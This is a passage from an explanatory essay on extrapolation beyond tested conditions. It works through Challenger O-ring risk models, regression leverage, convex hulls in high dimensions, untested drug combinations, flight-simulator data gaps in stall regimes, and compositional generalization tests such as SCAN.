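| Logit with squared temperature | 54% | 6% |
| No temperature effect | 5% | 0.5% |

Apart from the last, these models were almost indistinguishable between 53 and 81°F. Draper's distribution for the model with a squared term puts most of its probability near 0 or near 1, so that model's 54% is not a prediction of moderate risk. The distribution splits this way because the fitted curve may keep rising or turn back down as the temperature falls, and the flight data provide little evidence of which.

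Combining all six models gave a mean of 88% and a 90% interval from 33% to 100%. Dalal and colleagues, using only the logit model, had obtained an interval from 50% to 100%. Draper calculated that his wider distribution contains about as much information as observing one joint at 31°F, while theirs contains about as much as observing three.

The interval stays above zero partly because of an assumption from engineering. Draper cites an analysis by Lavine that assumed no particular curve, only that joints fail independently and that the risk never falls as the temperature drops. Its best estimate could lie anywhere from 33% to 100%. Two of the six joints (33%) eroded at 53°F, so under the second assumption the risk at 31°F must be at least that high. If each of six joints independently had a one-in-three chance of eroding, the chance of at least one eroding would be 91%.

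Seven flights had already returned with damaged field joints, so the probability of O-ring damage was not the probability of losing a shuttle. Dalal and colleagues had to extrapolate a second time, from damage to a complete failure of the joint, which had never happened in flight. They estimated the probability of a catastrophic failure at 31°F as at least 13%, compared with at least 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F. These estimates depend on more assumptions than the damage curve does, but they don't need to be precise to show that NASA should have waited for warmer weather, because a 13% chance of killing the crew was much too high.

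The ground tests are harder to reconcile with the curves. The Commission's table includes firings of test motors at 40, 45 and 49°F, none of which damaged the O-rings. The published fit would put the probability of damage at 97% or more for each firing. Either the curve is too steep or a ground firing is safer than a flight at the same temperature. The Commission gives some support for the second explanation, since the test motors lay on their sides and were not set up as they would be for flight. If that explanation is right, the 40°F firing did little to extend the range tested for flight.

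### Leverage

Leverage measures how far an input lies from the centre of the data used to fit a regression. For one variable and n data points with mean x̄, the leverage of an input x is

h(x) = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

The 23 temperatures in Simonoff's list have a mean of 69.6°F, and their squared deviations from the mean add up to 1,096. The leverage at 31°F is therefore 1/23 + 38.6²/1,096, or about 1.40. For the coldest flight, at 53°F, it is 0.29. With the Commission's temperatures, the leverage at 31°F is 1.35, so the difference between the lists hardly matters here.

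In an ordinary straight-line regression, the variance of the fitted line at x is the leverage h(x) times the variance of a single measurement. When the leverage is above 1, the line fitted to all the data estimates the average outcome at x less precisely than one direct measurement there would. At 31°F, the leverage is 1.40, so the standard error of the line is √1.40, or 1.18, times the standard deviation of a single measurement. At the mean temperature, it is only 0.21 times that standard deviation.

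A point inside the dataset can have a leverage of at most 1, and the average over the dataset is the number of fitted coefficients divided by n, here 2/23 or 0.087. A customary warning level is three times the average, or 0.26. The 53°F flight exceeds this level, so that one flight strongly influenced the fitted line. Any new launch below about 54°F would have exceeded it too. That temperature is very close to the engineers' limit of 53°F, which was simply the temperature of the coldest flight.

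The formula uses only the temperatures, so anyone could have calculated the leverage of a launch at 31°F without knowing which flights had damage. But it measures uncertainty on the assumption that the straight line is correct. For the spring, it would show that the prediction at 10 kg is less certain, but not that the metal might deform.

For a logistic fit, the leverage calculation also weights each flight by how informative its outcome is. Most of the warm flights had a predicted probability of damage close to zero, so they get little weight. Simonoff obtained a leverage of 0.48 for the 53°F flight this way, higher than the 0.29 from temperatures alone. Omitting one warm flight, at 75°F with two damaged rings, raised his estimated probability of damage to a single O-ring at 31°F from 82% with all 23 flights to 96%.

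### Which evidence justified caution?

The fitted trend, the physics of cold rubber and the absence of data were all reasons not to launch, but they support different conclusions.

Of the three, only the trend identifies a problem within the tested range. The engineers' proposed limit would have allowed a launch at 55°F, although every flight at 63°F or below had damaged a field joint. *Representation and Misrepresentation* reports that Edward Tufte, a graphic designer and statistician, argued that the engineers had the information they needed but failed to display it clearly. A plot of all 23 flights would have answered the objection about the 75°F flight. But it would have had no data at 31°F, and anyone who distrusted the trend could have asked why the ground firings showed no damage.

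The physics of the O-rings supports the assumption that risk does not fall at temperatures colder than those in the data, and it makes the downward turn allowed by the squared-temperature model implausible. The Rogers Commission reports that a compressed O-ring at 75°F is five times more responsive in returning to its shape than one at 30°F. The metal parts finish moving apart about 0.6 seconds after ignition, so a stiff ring can respond too slowly to fill the widening gap between them.

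Knowing that a value is outside the tested range does not show how large the risk is. After the Challenger accident, investigators tested seals in a small rig that imitated the joint's movement. With an initial gap of 0.020 inches, the rings usually sealed even at 25°F. With a gap of 0.004 inches, which squeezed them more tightly, they failed at 25°F, were marginal at 40 and 50°F, and sealed consistently without gas leaking past them only from 55°F. A tightly squeezed ring fills its groove, so gas cannot get behind it and push it into place. The failed joint probably had an average gap of 0.004 inches. Cold was therefore most dangerous when the joint was tight, which nobody had established before the launch.

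Before the accident, the engineers did not have these results, but they had tests showing that cold made the rings slower to recover. They argued from the direction of that effect and from the lack of flights below 53°F. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, told the Rogers Commission that they did not know how much further they could go and were "concerned with the unknown".

A lack of data is not in itself evidence of harm, and every programme has to go beyond its experience at some point. The 53°F flight, launched in January 1985, was the coldest up to then, four degrees below the previous minimum. A strict rule against new temperatures would have ruled it out, along with a launch at 82°F, where neither the trend nor the physics suggested any particular danger.

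But the participants had to decide whether to launch the next morning, so it mattered which side had the burden of proof. Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to prove that it was ready to fly, but that evening it tried and failed to prove that the motor would not work. With no flights near 31°F, neither side could have proved its case from the flight record. The lack of data was sufficient reason to wait, because a delay would do little harm compared with losing the crew. The physics strengthened the case for waiting by showing that the untested range was likely to be worse, not just different, and the exact height of a fitted curve at 31°F added much less.

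### The convex hull in many dimensions

With one variable, it is easy to tell whether an input lies inside the tested range. With several, the usual equivalent of the range is the convex hull, the smallest region that contains all the data points and the straight line between any two points in the region. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. Formally, a point is in the hull if it is a weighted average of the data points, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

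In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun define interpolation as prediction inside the convex hull of the training data and extrapolation as prediction outside it. They argue that above about 100 dimensions, a new point will almost never fall inside the hull of any dataset of realistic size. Each pixel value counts as a dimension, and even a small image has thousands, so by this argument image classifiers are almost always extrapolating.

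Part of their case is a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. For large d, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if the sample has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points. For d = 100, that is about 11 trillion points. Adding 20 dimensions multiplies that number by about 850.

New points fall outside the convex hull of the earlier data because their values occur together in a new way, not because any one value is unusually high or low. Take a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 cases with 100 independent measurements each. For one measurement, a new case falls between the lowest and highest earlier values with probability 999/1,001. It does so for all 100 measurements with probability (999/1,001)^100, or about 82%. Most new cases are therefore within every individual range, yet almost all of them lie outside the hull. Similarly, an aircraft's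 flight envelope limits speed and altitude together, not just separately.

Balestriero and colleagues also tested three standard image collections, MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet. They reduced the number of dimensions by keeping only some of the pixels or shrinking the images, then measured the share of test images that fell inside the hull of the training images. That share dropped rapidly as the number of dimensions grew. It dropped similarly when they replaced the pixels with the 512 features that a trained neural network computes from each image. With ten features chosen at random, at least 90% of test images were inside the hull for every collection. With 30, the figures were 14% for MNIST and 1% or less for the other two.

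Realistic images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, but this alone does not keep new images inside the hull. One experiment used data constructed along a single curve. A single number was enough to describe a position on the curve, but the curve bent through many dimensions, and new points on it were still usually outside the hull. The result depended on the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the data, which is two when that space is a plane.

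"Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation" concludes that whether an input lies inside the convex hull of the training data does not indicate how well a model will perform on it, since current models perform well on test images that are nearly all outside. The argument is convincing within its scope, because if almost every input is outside the hull, including the ones a model handles correctly, the boundary cannot separate safe inputs from dangerous ones.

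Distance from the data can still matter. On the shuttle's temperature scale, 52°F and 31°F are both outside the tested range, but their leverages are 0.33 and 1.40. Similarly, a test image of a cat can lie just outside the hull of the training images, while an X-ray lies much farther away. Hull membership doesn't distinguish between the two images, and for several variables a measure of distance is more informative. The good performance that Balestriero and colleagues mention is mostly on test images collected in the same way as the training images. It shows that models can handle the slight novelty of an ordinary new image, but not that they can handle an input far from all the training images.

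The result is another reason to state which features make an input out-of-distribution. For a single variable that plausibly affects the outcome, such as temperature, body size or age, the tested range is still easy to state, and a value beyond it is a reason for caution whatever the geometry of the full input.

Task duration is another such variable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model working autonomously for very long periods failed in ways the company's existing evaluations had not captured, and that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. That model was also new, so the longer duration may not explain all of the failures.

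## New combinations of familiar conditions

An input can be new even when each of its values is well within the tested range. For example, thousands of people may have taken one drug and thousands more another, while nobody on record has taken both. A developer who checks the drugs one at a time will find plenty of cases for each and may not notice that no case includes both.

Suppose an invented trial measures the average blood pressure, in mmHg, of patients who take neither of two drugs, only drug A, or only drug B:

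| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 160 | 145 |
| With A | 150 | not tested |

Let f(a, b) be the average pressure, where a is 1 for patients who take A and 0 for those who don't, and b is the same for B. If the effects add, A lowers the pressure by 10 whether or not the patient also takes B, and the three tested cells determine the fourth:

f(1,1) = f(1,0) + f(0,1) − f(0,0)

This gives 150 + 145 − 160, or 135.

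But conditions can interact, meaning that their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. If both drugs block the same receptor and B alone blocks nearly all of it, adding A leaves the pressure near 145. If A slows the removal of B from the blood, B builds up, and the pressure might fall to 115. The tested cells are the same in each case, so we cannot tell from them whether the pressure with both drugs would be 115, 135 or 145.

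Testing more patients in the same three cells doesn't help. With a term for the interaction, the formula becomes

f(a, b) = 160 − 10a − 15b + d · ab

and the product ab is zero for every patient in the trial. Any value of d fits equally well, just as any multiple of the extra term fitted the spring at the four tested weights.

The usual error estimate does not reveal this. If each cell contains 100 patients whose pressures have a standard deviation of 15, each average has a standard error of 1.5. The additive prediction combines three averages, so its standard error is √3 × 1.5, or about 2.6. The 2.6 in the result, 135 ± 2.6, measures only chance variation between patients and is calculated as if d were zero.

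Whether effects add also depends on the scale, so someone who assumes "no interaction" has to specify which scale they mean. Suppose a side effect has a risk of 1% with neither drug, 2% with A alone and 3% with B alone. Adding the extra risks predicts 4% for the pair. But A doubles the risk and B triples it, so multiplying predicts 6%, as would an additive model of the logarithm of the risk.

Developers often assume additivity because it reduces testing. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 2^10, or 1,024, combinations. If all the effects add, 11 tests determine the rest: one with no condition present and one for each condition alone. If the conditions can also interact in pairs, the developer needs another 45 tests, one for each pair. If any group of conditions can interact in its own way, the developer has to test all 1,024 combinations.

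### Too many pairs to test

Medicine has far more than ten conditions to combine. In *Can Financial Economics Cure Cancer?*, Lo (2021) counts about 2,800 approved drugs, which form about 3.9 million pairs and 3.65 billion triples. Testing every pair would take about 3,900 years at 1,000 pairs a year. Testing each triple on a different person would require nearly half of the people alive.

Lo, a financial economist, was interested in helpful combinations such as the AIDS cocktail, whose drugs do little individually but together make a deadly disease manageable. He argues that every pair of drugs would need its own series of trials for safety and efficacy. Counting every possible pair overstates the practical problem because doctors never prescribe most of them, but they do prescribe many rare sets, as the US insurance claims showed.

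One response is to look up the known pairs and build larger sets from them. Kaytser and Zhang (2021) did this for 44 headache drugs in *Non-interacting, Non-opioid, and Non-barbiturate Containing Acute Medication Combinations in Headache*. They accepted a set of three or four drugs if DrugBank, an online database of drug interactions, listed no interaction between any two of them.

| Drugs in the set | Possible sets | Sets with no listed interaction |
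|---|---|---|
| 2 | 946 | 123 |
| 3 | 13,244 | 67 |
| 4 | 135,751 | 2 |

This method assumes that three drugs cannot interact in a way that no two of them do. It also treats a missing record as evidence of safety, so it cannot distinguish pairs that nobody has studied from harmless ones. Ubrogepant appears in 96 of the 192 accepted sets, and Kaytser and Zhang acknowledge that this may be because the drug was new and little data existed on it.

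The database also lists theoretical interactions regardless of severity, and Kaytser and Zhang say that some of them may never appear in practice. Many of the rejected sets are therefore probably safe, especially those made up of well-studied drugs, while the list may miss harmful combinations that involve new ones.

### Predicting an untested pair from an enzyme

Researchers can use knowledge of how drugs interact to predict the effects of some untested combinations. A common mechanism involves the liver enzymes that break drugs down.

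When a patient takes a drug regularly, its level in the blood rises until the body removes it as fast as it comes in. The rate of removal is the level multiplied by a number called the clearance, so at balance the level equals the rate of intake divided by the clearance. Suppose one enzyme provides a share f of the clearance, and a second drug blocks that enzyme completely. Only a share 1 − f of the clearance remains. The patient still takes the same dose, so the level rises until it is

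1/(1 − f)

times what it was. For f = 0.5 the level doubles, for f = 0.8 it rises fivefold and for f = 0.9 tenfold. These are upper limits, because the second drug may block only part of the enzyme's activity. If it blocks a share b, the factor is 1/(1 − bf). With f = 0.9 and half the enzyme blocked, the level rises by a factor of only 1.8.

The same reasoning extends to two blocking drugs. Suppose one enzyme clears 60% of a drug, another clears 30%, and the kidneys remove the last 10%. Blocking the first enzyme raises the drug's level by a factor of 2.5, and blocking the second raises it by a factor of 1.4. Adding the two increases would predict a factor of 2.9 for both together, and multiplying the factors would predict 3.6. The actual factor is 10, because only the kidneys are still removing the drug. Someone who knows how the drug is cleared can predict this effect without testing the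 combination, while both simple rules badly underestimate it.

Two drugs that lower blood fats, the statin cerivastatin and the fibrate gemfibrozil, proved dangerous in combination. Doctors had an obvious reason to prescribe both to patients whose blood fats stayed high. According to *Inhibition of CYP2C8 by Acyl Glucuronides of Gemfibrozil and Clopidogrel*, a 2022 review, gemfibrozil raised the level of cerivastatin by up to ten times. High levels can cause rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can lead to kidney failure. Several patients died, and the manufacturer withdrew cerivastatin worldwide.

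Two enzymes, CYP2C8 and CYP3A4, break down cerivastatin. Another review, *Dietary Modulation of CYP3A4 and Its Impact on Statins and Antidiabetic Drugs* (2025), describes the two routes as some protection against drugs that block one of them. This is true if each enzyme clears a substantial share of the drug. If each cleared half, blocking one would at most double the drug's level. A tenfold rise from blocking CYP2C8 alone would mean that it cleared about 90% of the drug, at least in the patients with the largest rise. Predicting the effect therefore requires knowing each enzyme's share of the clearance as well as which enzymes are involved.

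Once pharmacologists know that gemfibrozil leads to the blocking of CYP2C8, they can expect problems with other drugs that this enzyme clears, such as the diabetes drug repaglinide. The review of CYP2C8 reports that gemfibrozil raised repaglinide levels 8.1-fold, and that adding itraconazole, an antifungal drug that blocks CYP3A4, brought the increase to as much as 19.4-fold.

By the formula, a factor of 8.1 leaves 12.3% of the original clearance and a factor of 19.4 leaves 5.2%, so itraconazole removed about 7% of the original clearance. On its own, that would raise the level of repaglinide by only 8%, but in a patient already taking gemfibrozil it multiplies the level by 2.4. The true effect of itraconazole alone may be larger than 8%, because the calculation ignores enzymes in the gut wall and the transport of drugs into the liver. Still, the calculation shows how a drug that looks harmless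 when combined with repaglinide alone can be dangerous when the patient also takes gemfibrozil.

This approach also needs far fewer measurements. If ten enzymes mattered, researchers could measure how much of each drug each enzyme clears and how strongly the drug blocks that enzyme. For 2,800 drugs, that is 56,000 measurements, whereas testing every pair of drugs would take nearly four million.

The predictions can still fail, as cerivastatin shows. The body makes a glucuronide from gemfibrozil, and this compound is the main inhibitor of CYP2C8, so a laboratory test that mixed only gemfibrozil with the enzyme could have underestimated the danger. The formula is also very sensitive to f when f is close to 1. An estimate of f between 0.85 and 0.95 allows anything from a 6.7-fold to a 20-fold rise.

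A higher drug level may not fully explain the harm either. *Data Mining of the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System and Animal Experiments* (2025) found that statins and fibrates were each associated with rhabdomyolysis in reports to the US drug regulator, with a further effect when patients took both. In rats, cerivastatin also increased the concentration of gemfibrozil in muscle, so the interaction may work in both directions. A calculation that tracks only cerivastatin through the liver would miss this effect on gemfibrozil.

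Weak blockers are also hard to judge. *Severe Rhabdomyolysis Associated with Simvastatin and Role of Ciprofloxacin and Amlodipine Coadministration* (De Schryver, Wittebole and colleagues, 2015) describes a patient who had tolerated the statin simvastatin but developed severe rhabdomyolysis after starting ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic that blocks CYP3A4 only weakly. The patient was also taking amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug. One case cannot prove that the combination caused the reaction, since age, genes and dose also affect the risk, but it is a reason not to dismiss a third drug just because it would have little effect when combined with only one other.

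### The empty corners of the flight envelope

Aircraft designers understand the physics of flight well, but they still have to decide how to handle combinations of conditions they have not measured. An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of conditions in which it can fly safely, and three quantities matter most here. The angle of attack is the angle between the aircraft's long axis and the oncoming air, seen from the side. Sideslip is the angle at which the air comes from the left or right of the nose. The Mach number is the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound in the surrounding air.

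Raising the angle of attack increases lift until the air stops following the upper surface of the wing. Lift then drops, and the aircraft stalls. *Dynamics Modeling and Simulation of Large Transport Airplanes in Upset Conditions* (Foster, Cunningham and colleagues at NASA and Boeing, 2005) describes a typical airliner that stalls at about 12°. A device shakes the control column at about 11° to warn the pilot. With the nose-up control fully applied, the aircraft can reach about 25° in steady flight, and deliberately wrong control inputs in a simulator took it past 40°.

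Before this research, wind-tunnel tests covered only part of that range. Foster and colleagues explain that manufacturers typically measured angles of attack up to just beyond the stall with zero sideslip. Manufacturers measured sideslip only up to the angle of attack that triggers the stall warning, and only as far as a crosswind landing requires. The data therefore included both sideslip and angles of attack beyond the stall, but not in combination.

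A simulator usually looks up the forces on the aircraft in a rectangular table, with angle of attack along one side and sideslip along the other, so engineers had to fill the empty corner by extrapolation or estimate. This is a larger version of the blood-pressure table, and the assumption of no interaction fails exactly where data is missing. Up to about 12°, the force that rolls the aircraft changes almost in proportion to sideslip. At higher angles of attack, the relation is no longer close to proportional, and the same sideslip can make the aircraft less stable instead of steadying it.

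Wind-tunnel data also lack combinations of high speed and very large angles. Tunnels can swing and rotate a model through such angles only at low Mach numbers, and tests at high Mach numbers cover a much smaller range. Researchers in SUPRA, a European Union project that ran from 2009 to 2012, tested angles of attack from −20° to 90° at low speed, with up to 30° of sideslip either way. They had no such data near cruising speed, although an airliner can stall at some of those untested combinations of speed and angle without exceeding its structural limits.

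The SUPRA researchers filled the corner by assuming that the lift curve keeps the same basic shape at every speed:

C(M, α) = C₀(M) + k₁(M) · C*(k₂(M) · α)

C is the lift coefficient, which measures lift independently of the aircraft's size and air pressure. M is the Mach number, α is the angle of attack, and C₀ is the lift coefficient at zero angle. C* is the change in lift with angle of attack measured at Mach 0.4. The factors k₁ and k₂, determined from the measurements at smaller angles, stretch that curve vertically and horizontally. This assumption is weaker than additivity because it lets speed change the effect of the angle of attack. But it rules out a stall that changes the curve's shape, as shock waves on the wing might cause at high speed.

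Aerodynamic data also has a gap related to size, because small models and full-size aircraft have different Reynolds numbers, which describe how much the air's viscosity affects the flow. *Aerodynamic Modeling for Post-Stall Flight Simulation of a Transport Airplane*, by Abramov, Goman and colleagues, gives a range of 0.5 to 1 million for wind-tunnel tests and 20 to 50 million for real flight. Flight tests use full-size aircraft at ordinary angles of attack, and wind-tunnel tests use small models at extreme angles, so neither provides data on a full-size aircraft deep in a stall.

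The model in the SUPRA wind-tunnel tests showed no autorotation, the continued rolling that occurs when a descending wing stalls more deeply than the other. Abramov and colleagues used a computer to calculate the airflow around a similar aircraft at Reynolds numbers of 1 million and 32.6 million. Autorotation appeared at both, and its peak strength doubled at the higher number. A simulator that used the wind-tunnel data unchanged might therefore omit a roll that a pilot would have to stop. The calculations are not flight measurements, and they used a different, tailless aircraft shape, so the doubling may not apply exactly to the SUPRA model.

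Foster and colleagues found that small models underestimated lift near the stall but agreed well with flight-validated data at higher angles, where the air had already separated from most of the wing. An engineer therefore cannot correct for size by adding the same amount at every angle.

### What training simulators left out

Airlines train pilots in simulators for emergencies that are too dangerous to practise in flight. One such emergency is an upset, in which the aircraft unintentionally departs from its normal attitude or speed and the pilots can lose control. Foster and colleagues, drawing on studies from 1998 and 2001, reported that the aerodynamic databases for large airliners were "typically not designed to be accurate for upset conditions". Certification required little of simulators outside the normal flight envelope, and nobody normally measured the forces there.

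Errors in one existing training simulator show why this mattered. The simulator held the effect of the elevator, which pitches the nose up and down, constant above an angle of attack of 20°, but in the wind tunnel the elevator lost effectiveness as the tail entered the disturbed air behind the wing. The simulator also extended the curve for the aircraft's pitching tendency from 20° to 30° and held it constant beyond that. As a result, the simulated aircraft was too stable between 20° and 30° and not stable enough above 30°.

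A pilot who practised recoveries in this simulator could learn to expect more control than the real aircraft would have, which instructors call negative training. An industry training guide from 1998 therefore advised keeping manoeuvres inside the range where the simulator's data were valid. This avoided negative training, but it also prevented pilots from practising recovery from a full stall.

To improve the existing simulator, the NASA and Boeing researchers tested small model aircraft in wind tunnels at angles of attack up to 85° and sideslip up to 45° either way. They added the results to the simulator, mainly changing the part beyond the stall. They could not check the new version against a large airliner at every angle, because flying one that far out of control could break it up. Even the flight tests that gradually extend an aircraft's envelope stop well short of those conditions.

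They used several partial checks instead. The new model followed the aircraft's motion in a recorded flight-test stall much better than the old one did, including the sudden swings to the side. They also compared the model with accident data, though flight recorders often gave poor information after the stall. These checks supported the model in conditions similar to those of the recorded flights, but Foster and colleagues described the simulator results as preliminary. With the flaps down, for example, the angle at which the simulated aircraft lost control and the strength of its instability appeared to need correction.

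Comparing a simulated flight with a real one is difficult because small errors build up. A slight error in how fast the aircraft starts to roll can become a large error in its bank angle a few seconds later. For long manoeuvres, Foster and colleagues therefore preferred to use the model to calculate the forces at each moment from the speed, angles and rotation recorded in the real flight. They then compared these with the forces the aircraft had experienced. This tests the table of forces directly, but only for combinations of speed, angles and rotation that occurred in the recorded flight.

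Flying small aircraft by remote control can add more combinations. NASA's AirSTAR programme used models at 5.5% of full size, weighing about 55 to 60 pounds, which pilots on the ground could deliberately stall. Cunningham, Foster and colleagues explain in *Practical Application of a Subscale Transport Aircraft for Flight Research* that these models rotate about 4.3 times faster than the full-size aircraft, because time scales with the square root of length. Researchers can correct for this, but they consider the aerodynamic results valid only below Mach 0.45, and the models also have much lower Reynolds numbers than an airliner. These tests therefore also left the high-speed combinations without valid data.

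The SUPRA researchers made the strength of autorotation in their model adjustable, from none, as in the wind tunnel, to the strong effect in the computer calculations. Test and airline pilots flew the model in three simulators, and their comments helped the researchers choose the settings. The pilots judged the result representative of a generic airliner and suitable for training. Their judgement is useful evidence because they know how aircraft stall, but it is weaker than an independent test because pilots' opinions had also shaped the model. It also does not show that the model matches any particular type of airliner.

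In 2009 a Colgan Air flight stalled and crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that a US law then directed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to make airlines provide stall and upset training in simulators by 12 March 2019. In 2016 the FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards for Extended Envelope and Adverse Weather* set new technical standards for simulating full stalls and recovery from upsets. The Foundation also reports that the FAA warned before the deadline that many simulators still lacked the data for these exercises.

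As of July 2026, the eCFR's *§ 121.423 Pilots* requires airline pilots to practise upset recovery and to experience recovery from a full stall with an instructor's guidance. They must repeat this training every 24 months in a simulator of Level C or higher, the upper FAA grades. An airline without access to suitable simulators can ask to use another method, but each approval lasts at most 12 months.

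The 1998 advice to keep upset training inside the normal envelope is therefore out of date for US airlines, as is the 2005 description of what certification requires. But it is still unsafe to measure every combination in a full-size aircraft. Under the new standards, simulators must meet criteria for high angles of attack, and test pilots must judge how the simulators behave in a stall. Those pilots may have stalled only a similar aircraft, not the one being simulated.

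## How trained models handle combinations they have not seen

Researchers use the term "compositional generalization" for correct behaviour on unseen combinations of parts that each appeared in training. They can test for it with combinations whose right answers they know, unlike engineers filling the empty corner of a simulator's table, who do not know the right values. For example, they can test a model that has seen red circles and blue squares on a red square, where the right answer is clear because an object's colour does not depend on its shape. If the model fails, the cause lies in the model or its training, not in an unmeasured interaction.

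### Withholding some of the combinations

In the standard experiment, researchers label each input by its factors, such as shape and colour. They withhold some combinations, train a model on the rest and test it on the withheld ones. A small grid might look like this:

| | Circle | Square | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | withheld | training | training |
| Blue | training | withheld | training |
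| Green | training | training | withheld |

The training data includes each colour with two shapes and each shape in two colours. If the model has learned to recognise colour and shape separately, it will label a red circle correctly.

Now suppose the researchers train only on the three cells marked "withheld": red circles, blue squares and green triangles. A model can classify every training image correctly by colour alone, and a model that does this will call a red square a circle. A million more images of the same three kinds would not correct the error, just as more patients in the three tested cells could not show how two blood-pressure drugs interact.

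Each withheld combination in the grid is one factor away from the nearest training combination. A red circle, for example, differs from a red square only in shape. A test case two factors away requires a third factor, such as size. If objects are circles or squares, red or blue, and small or large, a model could be trained on the small red circle and the three objects that differ from it in one factor: the small red square, the small blue circle and the large red circle. A small blue square is then one factor away from the nearest training object, and a large blue square is two away.

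In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 vision models on six image datasets and varied the minimum number of factors that a test image shares with its nearest training image. When that minimum was zero, so that test images could have values never seen in training, no model generalised properly on any dataset. When the test combinations had all appeared in training, almost every model was perfect. On two datasets of simple shapes, most models scored close to 100% as long as test images shared at least two factors with a training image, but struggled when some shared only one. Accuracy on unseen combinations is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many factors they share with the training data.

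These tests have an obvious right answer only because the researchers chose the rule. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (Ejaz and Bareinboim, 2026) proves that data on some combinations of objects cannot determine what happens in an unseen combination without further assumptions. In the paper's example, each car in the training scenes obeys at most one traffic signal, and it usually brakes when that signal tells pedestrians to walk. The data fit a rule that a car usually brakes when any of its signals is on "walk" and a rule that it usually brakes when an odd number of them are equally well. In a new scene where a car has two signals, both on "walk", and no pedestrian is crossing, the first rule gives an 80% chance of braking and the second gives 20%. A model passes a withheld-combination test because its built-in bias toward some rules over others happens to match the researchers' rule.

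### SCAN and what later models did with it

Much of this work goes back to a test of simple commands called SCAN. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, generated 20,910 commands from 13 words and paired each with a sequence of actions. "Jump twice", for example, means two jumps. They trained recurrent neural networks, the usual language architecture of the time, and withheld commands in four ways:

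| Commands withheld from training | Best accuracy on them |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| All that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All that combine "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
| All that combine "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

In each of the last two tests, the network learned one command only on its own. It had still seen how turning left fits into longer sequences, because that action also occurs in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", whereas it had never seen a jump in a longer sequence.

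Which commands a network was trained on mattered much more than how many. In a separate run, Lake and Baroni trained a network on a random 4% of the commands, about 840 of them, and it got about 93% of the others right. In the length test, a network trained on 16,990 commands got at most 20.8% right. Part of the difficulty was ending the output at the right point, since the best network reached 60.2% when it was given the correct length.

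When the researchers added 8 longer commands containing "jump" to the training data, accuracy on the others rose to 38.3%. It reached 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. The networks had to train on several combinations containing "jump" before they could use it in new ones, whereas a person would probably need none.

Large language models have since solved the length test with help from people. *Induced Natural Language Rationales and Interleaved Markup Tokens Enable Extrapolation* (2022) lists 8.2% accuracy for a version of GPT-3 trained further on the SCAN examples, and 99.7% for least-to-most prompting. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes that method, which gives the model 8 examples of how to split a long command into short ones and 14 of how to translate short ones. The researchers chose the 14 to cover the meaning of all SCAN commands.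 A pretrained model can evidently carry out the composition once people have shown it how to split the task into parts, but it is less clear that it would have found the parts by itself.

*A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, still fail on longer sequences and new sentence patterns when trained directly on SCAN. The paper's own system scored 99.59% on the full set, but it was trained to learn rules in general, using randomly generated grammars instead of SCAN commands. In *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025), a small transformer with recurring phrase patterns added to its input reached only 47.8% on SCAN's "jump" test. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) compared ordinary training on correct answers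 with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that here rewarded the final result. GRPO did better, but accuracy fell with both methods as the required sequences grew longer.

### Changing the model or its objective

An ordinary vision network computes one set of features from an image and uses it for every label, so information about colour can leak into its judgement of shape. The most direct remedy is to train a separate network for each factor. Camposampiero and colleagues found that this improved accuracy on withheld combinations by 21.38% on average over the strongest ordinary architecture, but it made the model several times larger. They therefore proposed Attribute Invariant Networks, which have a separate first layer for each factor and share nearly everything after it. Errors about colour then never adjust the layer that extracts shape. The following figures give the percentage of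 withheld images on which a model got every factor right, for four of the six datasets:

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Attribute Invariant Network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 41.6 | 54.0 | 70.8 |
| I-RAVEN | 11.3 | 66.2 | 76.1 |
| Cars3D | 33.9 | 43.9 | 46.7 |
| CLEVR | 24.7 | 54.3 | 54.0 |
| Extra parameters | none | 6.4–16% | 300–600% |

The paper's headline figure is a 23.43% improvement over the ordinary network. This must mean percentage points, because the relative gains in the table run from 29% to almost 500%. Much of the improvement comes from one dataset, I-RAVEN, where the gain was 55 points. If the average weights all six datasets equally, gains on the other five averaged about 17 points.

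That is a real improvement for so few extra parameters, though the new networks still fail on nearly half of the withheld CLEVR images. Information about one factor can also leak into the layer for another. If every circle in the training data is red, the layer for shape can learn to detect red even though it is never trained on colour errors. Camposampiero and colleagues acknowledge that neither design guarantees full independence, and both need training images with a label for each factor, which ordinary photographs usually lack.

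The training objective can matter as much as the architecture, at least for models that generate images. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) compared two such models. DiT, a diffusion model, removes noise from an image step by step and predicts continuous numbers. MaskGIT fills in hidden parts of an image by choosing codes from a fixed list. The researchers trained both on some combinations of shape, colour and size, then used classifiers to check whether the models could generate the withheld combinations correctly. DiT learned to produce combinations two factors away from its training data, and MaskGIT did much worse.

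DiT and MaskGIT differ in several ways, so Farid and colleagues changed one at a time. Giving DiT images encoded with a list of codes made little difference by the end of training. A diffusion model that fills in hidden parts, as MaskGIT does, could still compose. A MaskGIT-like model improved greatly when it predicted continuous values instead of choosing codes. Replacing its continuous objective with diffusion added comparatively little. Adding a second, continuous objective to MaskGIT itself gave it part of the ability it lacked.

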